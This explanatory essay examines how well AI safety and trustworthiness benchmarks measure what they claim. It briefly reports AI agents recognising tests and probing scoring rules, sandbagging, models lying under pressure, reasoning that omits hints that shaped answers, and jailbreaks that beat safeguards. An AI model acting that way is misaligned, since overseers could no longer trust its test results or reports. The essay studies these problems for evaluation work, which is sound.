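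A safety property can be real even if its benchmark correlates highly with general capability. A hospital may benefit from a model that repeats fewer medical myths, even if the improvement came from making the model larger. But a developer can't cite the better TruthfulQA score as evidence of specific safety work, since a larger model would probably have scored higher anyway. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers leave such properties to general progress and work on the problems that persist or get worse as models improve.

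A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good either. Random scores would also have a low correlation, and CrowS-Pairs was one of the four datasets that Blodgett and colleagues had criticised three years earlier.

The choice of metric can create or remove the overlap. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. In a simplified version, a model that always states confidence *c* and is right with frequency *a* scores (*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). A model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that states 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time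 is off by ten points but gets a much better score, 0.0575, because the second term, *a*(1 − *a*), rewards accuracy, not calibration. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score across chat models. When they used a measure based only on the first term, the correlation fell to 0.20.

### Later tests of the overlap

Benchmarks that measure mathematical reasoning should agree with each other to some degree, and less with tests of other things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two conditions as the core of construct validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked both conditions for 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped benchmarks with similar aims under labels such as "reasoning" and "bias", then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

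Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they did with other reasoning benchmarks, so the two groups don't seem to measure separate abilities, at least in these models. Safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often disagreed with others under the same label, and some correlations were negative. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to rankings on other benchmarks with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was negative.

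One of the clearest cases is BBQ, which is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks (difference in average correlation 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A company could therefore raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning, even if the model still relied on stereotypes just as much.

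Low agreement can occur even when a benchmark is sound. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up five signs that need not correlate, so a sign can belong in the score even if it doesn't correlate with the rest. Bias may also consist of several different things. Desai and colleagues accept this point and treat weak correlations as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that a benchmark is bad. But if bias does have several parts, a buyer can learn little from a single score labelled "bias".

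*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) supports the same conclusion for safety as a whole. In an analysis of eight safety benchmarks, one underlying factor accounted for 47% of the variation in the models' results, and three factors accounted for 77%. One of the three was how strictly a model refuses requests. Stricter models tended to refuse more harmful requests but do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises models for refusing harmless ones. Averaging the two kinds of score could make a very strict model and a very permissive one look the same.

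Research on agents has not found a consistent link between capability and safety. According to *LPS-Bench* (2026), models that follow instructions better also tend to act more safely in long computer tasks, although the comparison excludes attempts in which the agent failed to carry out the task. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour, found almost no connection with capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the most capable and the most dangerous models in that study. On honesty, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models knew more but were no more honest when pressured to lie.

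Small samples explain some of the confusion. Wang and colleagues found that how well models recognised safe records in R-Judge had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores across their first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. The result also depended on the metric. When they counted success on both safe and unsafe records, the correlation across the 20 models was 0.71. A claim that safety rises or falls with capability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark, metric and models were used.

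### The effect of the scorer

Many safety benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and the judge's instructions can affect the result more than the questions do. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts from the scoring methods in five benchmarks of harmful answers, all based on AI companies' usage policies. They had 13 open models answer every prompt once, then scored every answer with all five methods.

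The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scoring method labelled 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe. The methods from the other four benchmarks labelled 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions method counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the strictest of the others, from JailbreakBench, requires specific harmful details. Neither is obviously wrong, but they define harm differently and so measure different things.

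Across the whole experiment, changing the scoring method typically shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, against 9.9). This was true of only eight of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The benchmarks agreed fairly well on which models were worst for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, hate or political campaigning. The average correlation between different benchmarks on privacy was 0.29, while the correlation between privacy and other categories within a single benchmark was 0.69. A model's privacy ranking therefore depended more on the choice of benchmark than on anything specific to privacy.

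Desai and colleagues found a similar effect across a wider range of benchmarks. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly, and sharing this method predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than covering the same subject did.

Other parts of the system can also determine the score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) because their providers' filters blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. These scores are useful to a customer who will have the same filters, but they don't show how the models would respond to a prompt that got through.

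Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that the AI RMF and the EU's AI Act both call for evaluation without specifying what makes it valid for a particular claim. A developer can therefore choose the prompts, judge and threshold that give the most favorable result. They recommend publishing the judge's version, instructions and threshold with each score, and showing whether the conclusion still holds when the scoring method changes.

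### From the test to the world

A model's training data may have included the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a certain kind of problem but has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions in a benchmark. Its expected score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%, and readers can't tell from the score alone that it is nine points too high. Models performed significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues attribute to probable contamination.

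Questions can leak without cheating, since people discuss them online and developers train models on text from the internet. Even if no question leaks, developers keep the training methods that raise their scores on popular benchmarks, so over time the methods come to suit those particular questions. Bean and colleagues recommend holding some questions back, testing for leaks, and marking the files with a "canary string", an unusual sequence of characters that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it.

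A saturated benchmark can show that models have reached a certain level, but not how far beyond it they are. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median one. Almost every model failed under the ForbiddenQuestions scoring method, which made it just as uninformative.

**Selective reporting.** On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the rating of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. On a chess-style scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of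 contests instead of half (1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64).

Companies can gain from this practice even if all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a typical chance error of 20 points, the highest of ten will be about 31 points too high on average. Experiments on the real site confirmed that companies could benefit from submitting identical or nearly identical versions. Readers can't correct for the effect unless they know how many versions a company tried.

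**Goodhart's law**, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Jacobs and Wallach write that many American school districts judged teachers by changes in their students' test scores, which encouraged teachers to "teach to the test". AI developers face similar incentives. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may be overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, and a higher rating would then partly reflect what the site's visitors like.

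Models may also recognise a test or try to discover its scoring rule, as the evaluator METR found in August 2026 when it investigated a group of AI agents.

**Different conditions of use.** An honest score on fresh questions can still mislead if the questions are more or less common in real life than in the test. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, these made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. The products are about 1 in 90,000 requests for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content, 0.0012, which does not match their own inputs.)

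The adjustment is accurate only if people's real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the benchmark. It also doesn't account for severity, even though one bad answer about self-harm could do far more damage than many sexual stories. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguished between levels of severity.

### The case for imperfect benchmarks

Even flawed benchmarks can often separate very good systems from very bad ones. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, leaving aside the ForbiddenQuestions method, Gemma-2-IT stayed among the three safest of the 13 models whichever prompts and scoring method they used. Two models modified to remove their refusal behaviour stayed among the four least safe. Rankings varied mostly for models in the middle, and one model adapted for finance ranged across nine places. A buyer could reasonably use such a benchmark to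 reject the worst candidates, but not to choose between two similar ones.

Failures can also be more informative than successes. A hundred refusals would not show that a chatbot never gives detailed instructions for fraud. If it gives them once, the developer has found a problem, even if the benchmark's definition of harm is vague and its prompts are unrepresentative.

Benchmarks are inexpensive to run, and better statistics are reducing the cost further. The UK AI Security Institute describes how the researchers who found the three safety factors also looked for the most informative questions. In the simplest version of their method, a question's information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of responding correctly, so a question with a 50% chance of success is about five times as informative as one with a 95% chance. By choosing each question based on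 the previous answers, the researchers could estimate a model's full score on several benchmarks from about ten questions, which cut the cost by 97–99%. The same approach can detect some simple cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, and can reveal that a provider has swapped one model for another.

Using fewer questions does not make a benchmark more valid, because a well-chosen subset still measures the wrong thing if the original did. But many of the faults can be fixed. *AIR-BENCH Live* updated the prompts of a 2024 benchmark, and the average safety score of 14 models fell by 0.06 under the same judge and metric. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.20, so the old prompts had probably made it look safer than it was. Desai and colleagues released their models' answers and scores, so the maker of a new bias benchmark can run it on some of the same models and check, at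 fairly low cost, whether it mostly measures reasoning.

The alternatives also have faults and usually cost more. Expert graders are slow and disagree with each other, as the reviewers of the 445 benchmarks did. A city would learn more about its welfare chatbot by following 1,000 real applicants than by running any benchmark. But it would have to wait months for the results, expose some applicants to wrong advice, and start again when the supplier changed the model.

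## Trustworthiness and how far each part of it can be scored

Trustworthiness is a broader construct than reasoning or bias, and two leading definitions differ on what it includes. ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022) defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", where stakeholders are the people and organisations with an interest in a system. It gives 15 example characteristics, including accuracy, safety and usability, and notes that different ones matter in different settings.

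NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST took its definitions of accuracy, robustness and safety from TS 5723, but fairness and explainability are not among the 15 characteristics that TS 5723 gives as examples.

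Under the ISO/IEC definition, fairness matters if stakeholders expect it. Suppose a landlord buys a tenant-screening program hoping it will reject most applicants with foreign names, and it does. The program meets his expectations but not those of the applicants, who are also stakeholders, and the definition doesn't settle whose expectations should prevail. NIST includes fairness regardless of what the buyer wants, but doesn't specify how much is enough.

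The ISO/IEC definition is stricter about evidence. It includes the word "verifiable", which requires measurement or other objective evidence, so a screening program that treats everyone fairly is not trustworthy if nobody can check this. ISO/IEC also apply the term "trustworthiness" to organisations. This matters for scoring because some of NIST's seven characteristics depend largely on what an organisation does, which no test of a system's outputs can measure.

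A system can also be trusted without being trustworthy. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a property of a system and for people's perception of it. If 90% of residents say in a survey that they trust the city's welfare chatbot, the survey has measured their perception. They may like its polite tone and not know that it turns away families who qualify. Treating the 90% as a measure of the chatbot's quality would be a failure of construct validity.

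### Valid and reliable

NIST treats validity and reliability as a precondition for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.

The best current test uses a representative sample of the actual task, counts different kinds of error separately, and repeats each question. The city could run such a test by putting each of its 1,000 imaginary households through the chatbot several times. It would measure, among other things, the share of eligible households the chatbot turned away and how often the chatbot changed its answer for the same household.

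Such a test covers only the conditions that the testers thought of. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, describes an experiment in which models handled false statements well when the prompt attributed the belief to another person, but much worse when the user claimed to hold it. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 64.4%. The two models named, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now old, but a test of plain factual questions would have missed the problem in both.

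A score also has to be converted to measure reliability over a period of time. Suppose the chatbot answers correctly in 99.9% of conversations, and the city has 500 conversations a day. If errors are independent, the chance of a week without an error is 0.999³⁵⁰⁰, or about 3%.

### Safe

A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. For chatbots, one of the most developed public tests is AILuminate, from the MLCommons consortium. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which covers 12 categories of hazard:

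- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice, which may be harmless in some products.

For most of the crime categories, a chatbot may describe the crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse it. The rules are looser for fiction, so a character in a story can urge an accomplice to rob a bank.

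Three suppliers wrote 24,000 prompts in English. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. No prompt imitates an expert attacker who adapts to the chatbot's answers.

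The chatbot answers each prompt once, and a group of language models classifies the answer as violating or not. MLCommons does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their classifications. A developer who knew could build the same models into a product to block every answer they would classify as violating, and the product would get a perfect score even if some of its answers were still unsafe.

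A system's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the rules. Every grade except the top one depends on the ratio of that score to a reference score. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring publicly downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numerical values adjusted in training) and uses the worse of their scores. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for 15 systems from 2024.

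| Grade | Violating answers | Systems with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% | None |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate | 4, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 9b |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 8, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 2, both from Mistral |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 1, OLMo 7b |

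Both Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their outputs. The grade therefore applies to the whole product, including any filters.

Because the scale is relative, a system's grade can change even when the system does not. Suppose the reference system violates the rules on 2% of prompts and a chatbot does so on 2.5%. The ratio is 1.25, and the chatbot's grade is Good. If better small models lower the reference rate to 1%, the same chatbot has a ratio of 2.5 and drops to Fair. The grading gets stricter as the technology improves, but a buyer can't translate "Good" into a rate of harmful answers without knowing the reference rate.

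The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. Each hazard has the same number of prompts, so a chatbot that violates the rules on 12% of prompts about weapons and on no other prompts gets the same overall score, 1%, as one that violates them on 1% of prompts for every hazard. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and a careful buyer would read those first.

The judges are another source of error. Ghosh and colleagues designed them to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so they often flag harmless ones. They also do this to the reference system's answers, which cancels only part of the effect on the ratio. Suppose a chatbot's true rate is 1%, the reference's is 2%, and the judges wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers. The measured rates are then about 2% and 3%, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the chatbot gets Good instead of Very Good. The researchers acknowledge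 that the margin of error can span several grades.

For specialised advice, the judges check whether the answer includes a disclaimer, not whether it is correct. A chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose of a common medicine, advise the user to consult a doctor, and pass. The prompts and rules also reflect American norms, and MLCommons held no public comment period during development. Each test is one question and one answer, so it cannot detect harm that builds up over a long conversation.

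Even a perfect result would not rule out rare failures. If a chatbot gave no violating answers to 1,000 prompts about weapons, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true violation rate for similar prompts would be about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Ghosh and colleagues state that the hazard categories are for classifying content, not for assessing the risk of actual harm. That risk also depends on who uses the chatbot, what they do with the answers and whether staff can shut it down, so a safety case for a particular product needs evidence on these points too.

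Version 1.0 is still the main English test. A French version followed in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons lists Chinese and Hindi as in development on its current page for the benchmark. The consortium has also written a first draft of principles for testing AI agents (MLCommons, 2026). The draft describes a series of maturity levels, in which an agent might qualify for ordinary conditions before anyone has shown that it can resist attackers.

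### Secure and resilient

Security covers protection against attacks, and resilience is the ability to withstand or recover from unexpected events. The most common public test of a chatbot's security is whether attackers can "jailbreak" it, or get around its safeguards with specially written prompts.

AILuminate has a draft companion test that compares a system's safety grade under ordinary prompts with its grade when the same kinds of request come with jailbreaking techniques. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for 39 systems. Under attack, 35 of them got a lower grade, six of those by two levels, and none did better than Good. On the results page, Good covers 7.7% to 23.1% violating answers. A system could therefore be graded Good even if more than a fifth of its answers to attacks were judged harmful, although some of those judgments may be false alarms. MLCommons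 withheld the systems' names, so the results cannot help a buyer choose between them.

Testing with a fixed list of attacks underestimates what a persistent attacker can do. In a preliminary study described by Ghosh and colleagues, the company PRISM Eval let a program revise its prompts based on the target system's answers, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often failed on another, so a fixed list may also favour systems that happen to resist the techniques on it.

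Another approach is to measure the attacker's costs. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A cost is easier to use in a risk assessment than a success rate, since it helps show which attackers could afford the attack. But the estimate covers only the methods the testers tried, and a cheaper one may soon appear.

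None of these tests covers the whole characteristic, because NIST also includes attacks on training data and the theft of models. A chatbot's answers will not show whether a former employee still has a server password, so evaluators need to inspect access controls, interview staff and try to break in. To test resilience, they can disable a database or a tool and see whether the system recovers, as in the tests of agents with broken tools.

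### Accountable and transparent

Both of these belong mostly to the organisation. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a family not to apply for a benefit. The city is accountable if somebody can trace the answer, has the authority to correct the mistake and is held responsible for it. A statement from the chatbot promising all this would not be evidence that the city had arranged it.

The city could test part of its accountability by submitting 50 trial complaints and recording how many reached a person who could change a decision, and how long that took. This would measure whether the complaints procedure works, but not whether managers suffer any consequences for ignoring a pattern of errors. An outside auditor might learn that from internal records.

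Researchers have a more developed measure of transparency, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as their training data, computing resources and the effects of their models. According to Stanford HAI, the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The fall exaggerates any decline in individual companies' openness, because the 2025 edition changed the criteria and added companies.

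The index counts disclosures, so a company can earn points for disclosing that its product is bad. NIST likewise says that transparency does not make a system accurate, secure or fair, but makes it easier to find out whether it is. A company can also earn points for a long technical report that does not help a resident find out why the chatbot turned her away.

### Explainable and interpretable

NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for what its output means in the context of its purpose. For a simple formula, both can be exact. If a program rejects an application because the applicant's income is $40 above the limit, it can print that reason, and the applicant can check it.

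A language model can also give a reason, but the reason may not be the true one. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. For the cases where the hint changed the model's choice, they counted how often the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

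The test is well designed because the researchers planted one of the real causes of the model's answer, so they knew what an honest explanation should include. For an ordinary answer, nobody knows all the causes. A model might reliably mention hints but leave out other influences, such as an applicant's name. Evaluators can test for that influence by changing only the name and comparing the answers, but they have to suspect it first.

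An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. To measure usefulness, researchers can show explanations to one group and not to another, then ask both to predict how the system will handle new cases. If the first group predicts no better but reports more trust, the explanations have increased trust without improving understanding. These experiments need human participants for each new product and audience, which is probably one reason Stanford HAI found no standardised data for tracking explainability over time.

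### Privacy-enhanced

A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them. In a membership inference test, evaluators mix records from the training data with records that were not in it, and an attack program guesses which are which. Suppose the program correctly identifies 30% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The model has leaked a lot, because random guessing would flag the same percentage of both groups.

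Differential privacy limits such leaks with a mathematical guarantee, which is stronger than a test because it covers every possible attack, including ones not yet invented. The developer adds random noise during training so that one person's record can have only a small effect on the result. In its basic form, including or removing the record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, the factor is 2.7, so an attack that wrongly identifies 1% of outside records as training data can correctly identify at most 2.7% of the training records.

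The guarantee depends on the choice of ε and on the software that implements it. Noise also reduces accuracy, especially for small groups. An error of 10 is 1% of a count of 1,000 but half of a count of 20. NIST warns that the loss of accuracy can affect decisions about fairness when data are scarce.

Both methods concern leaks from training data, but privacy also includes people's control over their information. A chatbot could pass a membership inference test while the city kept every conversation for ten years and shared them with the police. Evaluators would have to read contracts, retention rules and access records to find this out. Much of privacy, like much of security, therefore depends on the organisation's practices. AILuminate's privacy category covers only answers that contain sensitive personal information.

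### Fair, with harmful bias managed

The most informative fairness tests compare a system's error rates between groups in cases where the right answer is known. One of the best examples is NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, published in December 2019 by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American police records, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

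In its simplest use, a face recognition algorithm compares two photographs and gives a similarity score. A score above a set threshold counts as a match. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. In the higher-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data may matter. In the American police photographs, the rates were highest for American Indians. Women generally had higher rates than men, and children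 and the elderly had higher rates than other adults. False negative rates varied less, usually by a factor of less than three.

The consequences of a false match depend on the use. A false match on a phone can let a stranger unlock it, while one in a police database search can put an innocent person under investigation. When the researchers tested database searches, they could not detect any difference in false positives between groups for some of the most accurate algorithms. Whether face recognition is biased therefore depends on the algorithm and how it is used.

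NIST could measure these differences well for several reasons:

- **Known answers.** Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, and government records usually settle it. There is no comparable record for whether an essay deserved a better mark.
- **Group labels.** The records included sex and age, and either race or country of birth. Country of birth is an imperfect stand-in for ethnicity, but a company testing a chatbot often has no such information at all.
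- **Scale.** A group of 10,000 people provides about 50 million pairs of different people. With a false positive rate of one in 100,000, about 500 of the pairs would match, enough to estimate even a very low rate.
- **Control.** Developers submitted their software to NIST, which ran it on photographs they did not have and could apply one threshold to every group.

The study did not test cameras in airports or the officers who decide what to do with a match, and it was not designed to establish what caused the differences. NIST also did not say how large a difference would be acceptable.

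NIST has since made demographic comparisons a regular part of its tests. In 2023 it split the programme in two, and the part that measures recognition is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers can submit new algorithms, and NIST publishes false positive and false negative rates by demographic group. ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard from 2024, covers how to measure such differences in biometric systems.

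Even with good data, evaluators have to choose how to summarise the gap between groups. Suppose the false positive rates of four groups are 1, 1, 2 and 16 per 100,000. The worst rate is 16 times the best. One summary that NIST has used divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. The mean here is (1 × 1 × 2 × 16)^(1/4) ≈ 2.4, which gives a ratio of 6.7. Both ratios are correct, but if the limit were ten, the algorithm would fail on the first and pass on the second.

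Tests of fairness in chatbots are much less mature. AILuminate 1.0 does not cover bias. Ghosh and colleagues describe early work that gives a chatbot pairs of prompts differing only in gender and uses a program to compare how positive the two answers sound. A difference in tone may point to a stereotype, but it is much less directly connected to a real decision than a false match is.

### When fairness measures conflict

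Another advantage of face recognition is that both kinds of error are clearly bad and a better algorithm can reduce them for everyone. Decisions about people often require choosing between definitions of fairness. Suppose the city uses a program to flag benefit claims that probably contain mistakes, so that staff can delay payment and check them. The form is available only in English, and half of the claims from Spanish speakers contain a mistake, compared with a fifth of those from English speakers.

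In both groups, 80% of flagged claims really contain a mistake, and the program flags 80% of the claims with mistakes. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally. With 1,000 claims from each group, the results are as follows:

| | Spanish speakers | English speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a mistake | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, with a mistake | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, without a mistake | 100 | 40 |
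| Claims without a mistake | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A Spanish speaker who filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to have her payment delayed. She could reasonably call this unfair, but the city could reply that a flag means the same thing for everyone.

The conflict follows from arithmetic and not from a defect in the program. If *p* is the share of claims with mistakes (the base rate), *v* the share of flags that are right, and *r* the share of mistakes that the program catches, then

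false positive rate = *r* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *r* and *v* both at 0.8, the first two terms multiply to 0.2. The last term is 1 for a base rate of 50% and 0.25 for a base rate of 20%, which gives the 20% and 5% above. Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), after a dispute about software that American courts used to predict reoffending. When base rates differ, all three measures can be equal only in special cases, such as a program that never flags a correct claim.

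The city could equalise the false positive rates, but only by changing other measures. If it lowered the threshold for English speakers until their rate also reached 20%, the program would flag 160 of their correct claims. If it still caught 160 mistakes, half the flags would be wrong. In practice, a lower threshold would also catch more mistakes, so the groups would differ in the share of mistakes caught as well.

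Comparing the share of each group that the program flags gives another answer, 50% against 20%. The four-fifths rule in American employment law compares selection rates in a similar way. Choosing the right measure requires considering the harm from each error. If a flag only leads to a helpful phone call, catching mistakes equally often may matter most. If a flag delays rent money by a month, the false positive rate seems more important.

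If the city translated the form and Spanish speakers then made mistakes in 20% of claims, the conflict would disappear without any change to the program. A fairness test that takes the base rates as given, without examining their cause, would not reveal this remedy. NIST classes bias in an organisation's practices or in society, such as the untranslated form, as systemic bias. This is one of its three kinds of AI bias, alongside statistical bias and bias in human thinking.

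### The case for a single trust score

Buyers have to make a single decision about a product, so they would like a single trustworthiness score. *DecodingTrust* (2023), by Boxin Wang and colleagues, was an early attempt to provide one. It scored language models from 0 to 100 on toxicity, stereotypes, three kinds of robustness, privacy, ethics and fairness, and its leaderboard ranked them by the unweighted average of these eight scores. GPT-3.5 averaged 72.5 and GPT-4 averaged 69.2.

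That ranking depends on the weights. GPT-4 did better on two aspects, resisting text altered to confuse it (64.0 against 56.7) and handling unfamiliar styles and topics (87.6 against 73.6), which together make up a quarter of the average. If a buyer gave these two more than about 42% of the weight, split equally between them, and split the rest equally among the other six, GPT-4 would come first. Equal weights are not necessarily neutral, because nobody has shown that toxicity and privacy matter equally to a bank or any other buyer.

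The list of aspects also sets the weights. Three of the eight concern robustness, so robustness counts three times as much as privacy. *TrustLLM* (2024), by Yue Huang, Lichao Sun and colleagues, named eight dimensions of trustworthiness but tested 16 models on only six. It left out transparency and accountability, which are hard to benchmark. Averaging the six would give those two no weight, so a company could get full marks without being accountable to anyone.

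In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) tried to make the weighting less subjective. They represent trustworthiness requirements and their components as a network, then apply PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. The calculation is objective once the network exists, but much of the judgement has moved to an earlier step, when people decide what goes into the network and what links to what.

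Trade-offs also make trustworthiness hard to score. According to Stanford HAI, recent studies found that training a model to improve one dimension of responsible AI consistently made others worse. For instance, improving privacy can reduce fairness, and improving safety can reduce accuracy. If a model gains five points on privacy and loses five on fairness, its average score stays the same, even though some people are better off and others worse off. NIST says analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it. It also says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which is an argument against averaging.

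*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids a single score. It proposes reporting a profile of eight dimensions, each in a band from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"). Evaluators who need a summary for a particular decision must choose and justify the weights before scoring, so that a company can't try different weights until its product wins. A dimension that nobody can test for a given system gets "not applicable" instead of zero.

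The framework also has vetoes. If at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety band is 0 however well it does on other safety tests. If an agent asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact actions, its band for human oversight cannot exceed 1.

The thresholds are still arbitrary. For most scores where higher is better, 60% and 79% both count as "good", while 80% is "excellent". A face recognition system that was right 80% of the time would be rated "excellent", even though it would be useless at a border. An agent with 19% unsafe actions does not trigger the veto, and the default bands for rates that should be low classify 19% as "adequate". Raza and colleagues allow evaluators to revise the thresholds between rounds and acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in real deployments.

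The best argument for a single score is that people combine the characteristics anyway. A procurement officer who reads eight bands and picks a product has weighted them, perhaps without noticing, and a published formula would at least let others criticise the weights. This is a good reason to write down the weights for one decision, but a weaker reason to adopt a universal trust score, because a hospital and a games company should not use the same weights.

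Single grades make more sense for narrower properties. AILuminate's overall grade combines 12 hazards, but it measures each one the same way, by the share of answers that break a written rule. In February 2026 the consortium announced plans for a risk label that would help non-specialists use its benchmark results when buying or approving AI systems. MLCommons (2026) presents the label as a complement to procedural standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers could use it to screen chatbots for harmful answers, provided they don't treat it as an assessment of bias, data retention or the manufacturer's complaints procedure.

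Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) argue in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* that developers lack a systematic way to connect technical properties to the principles in laws and guidelines. They propose a shared vocabulary for describing these connections but warn against using the resulting tool as a stamp of approval.

A buyer can avoid much of the weighting by setting a minimum standard for each characteristic before comparing products. The city could reject any chatbot that wrongly turns away more than 2% of eligible households, any whose error rate for Spanish speakers is more than twice that for English speakers, and any supplier that keeps conversations for longer than 30 days. It could then choose the cheapest of the rest. The city would still have to defend each limit, but residents could debate how many families may be wrongly turned away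 and how long conversations may be kept, rather than points on a trust scale.

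## Testing AI systems in use

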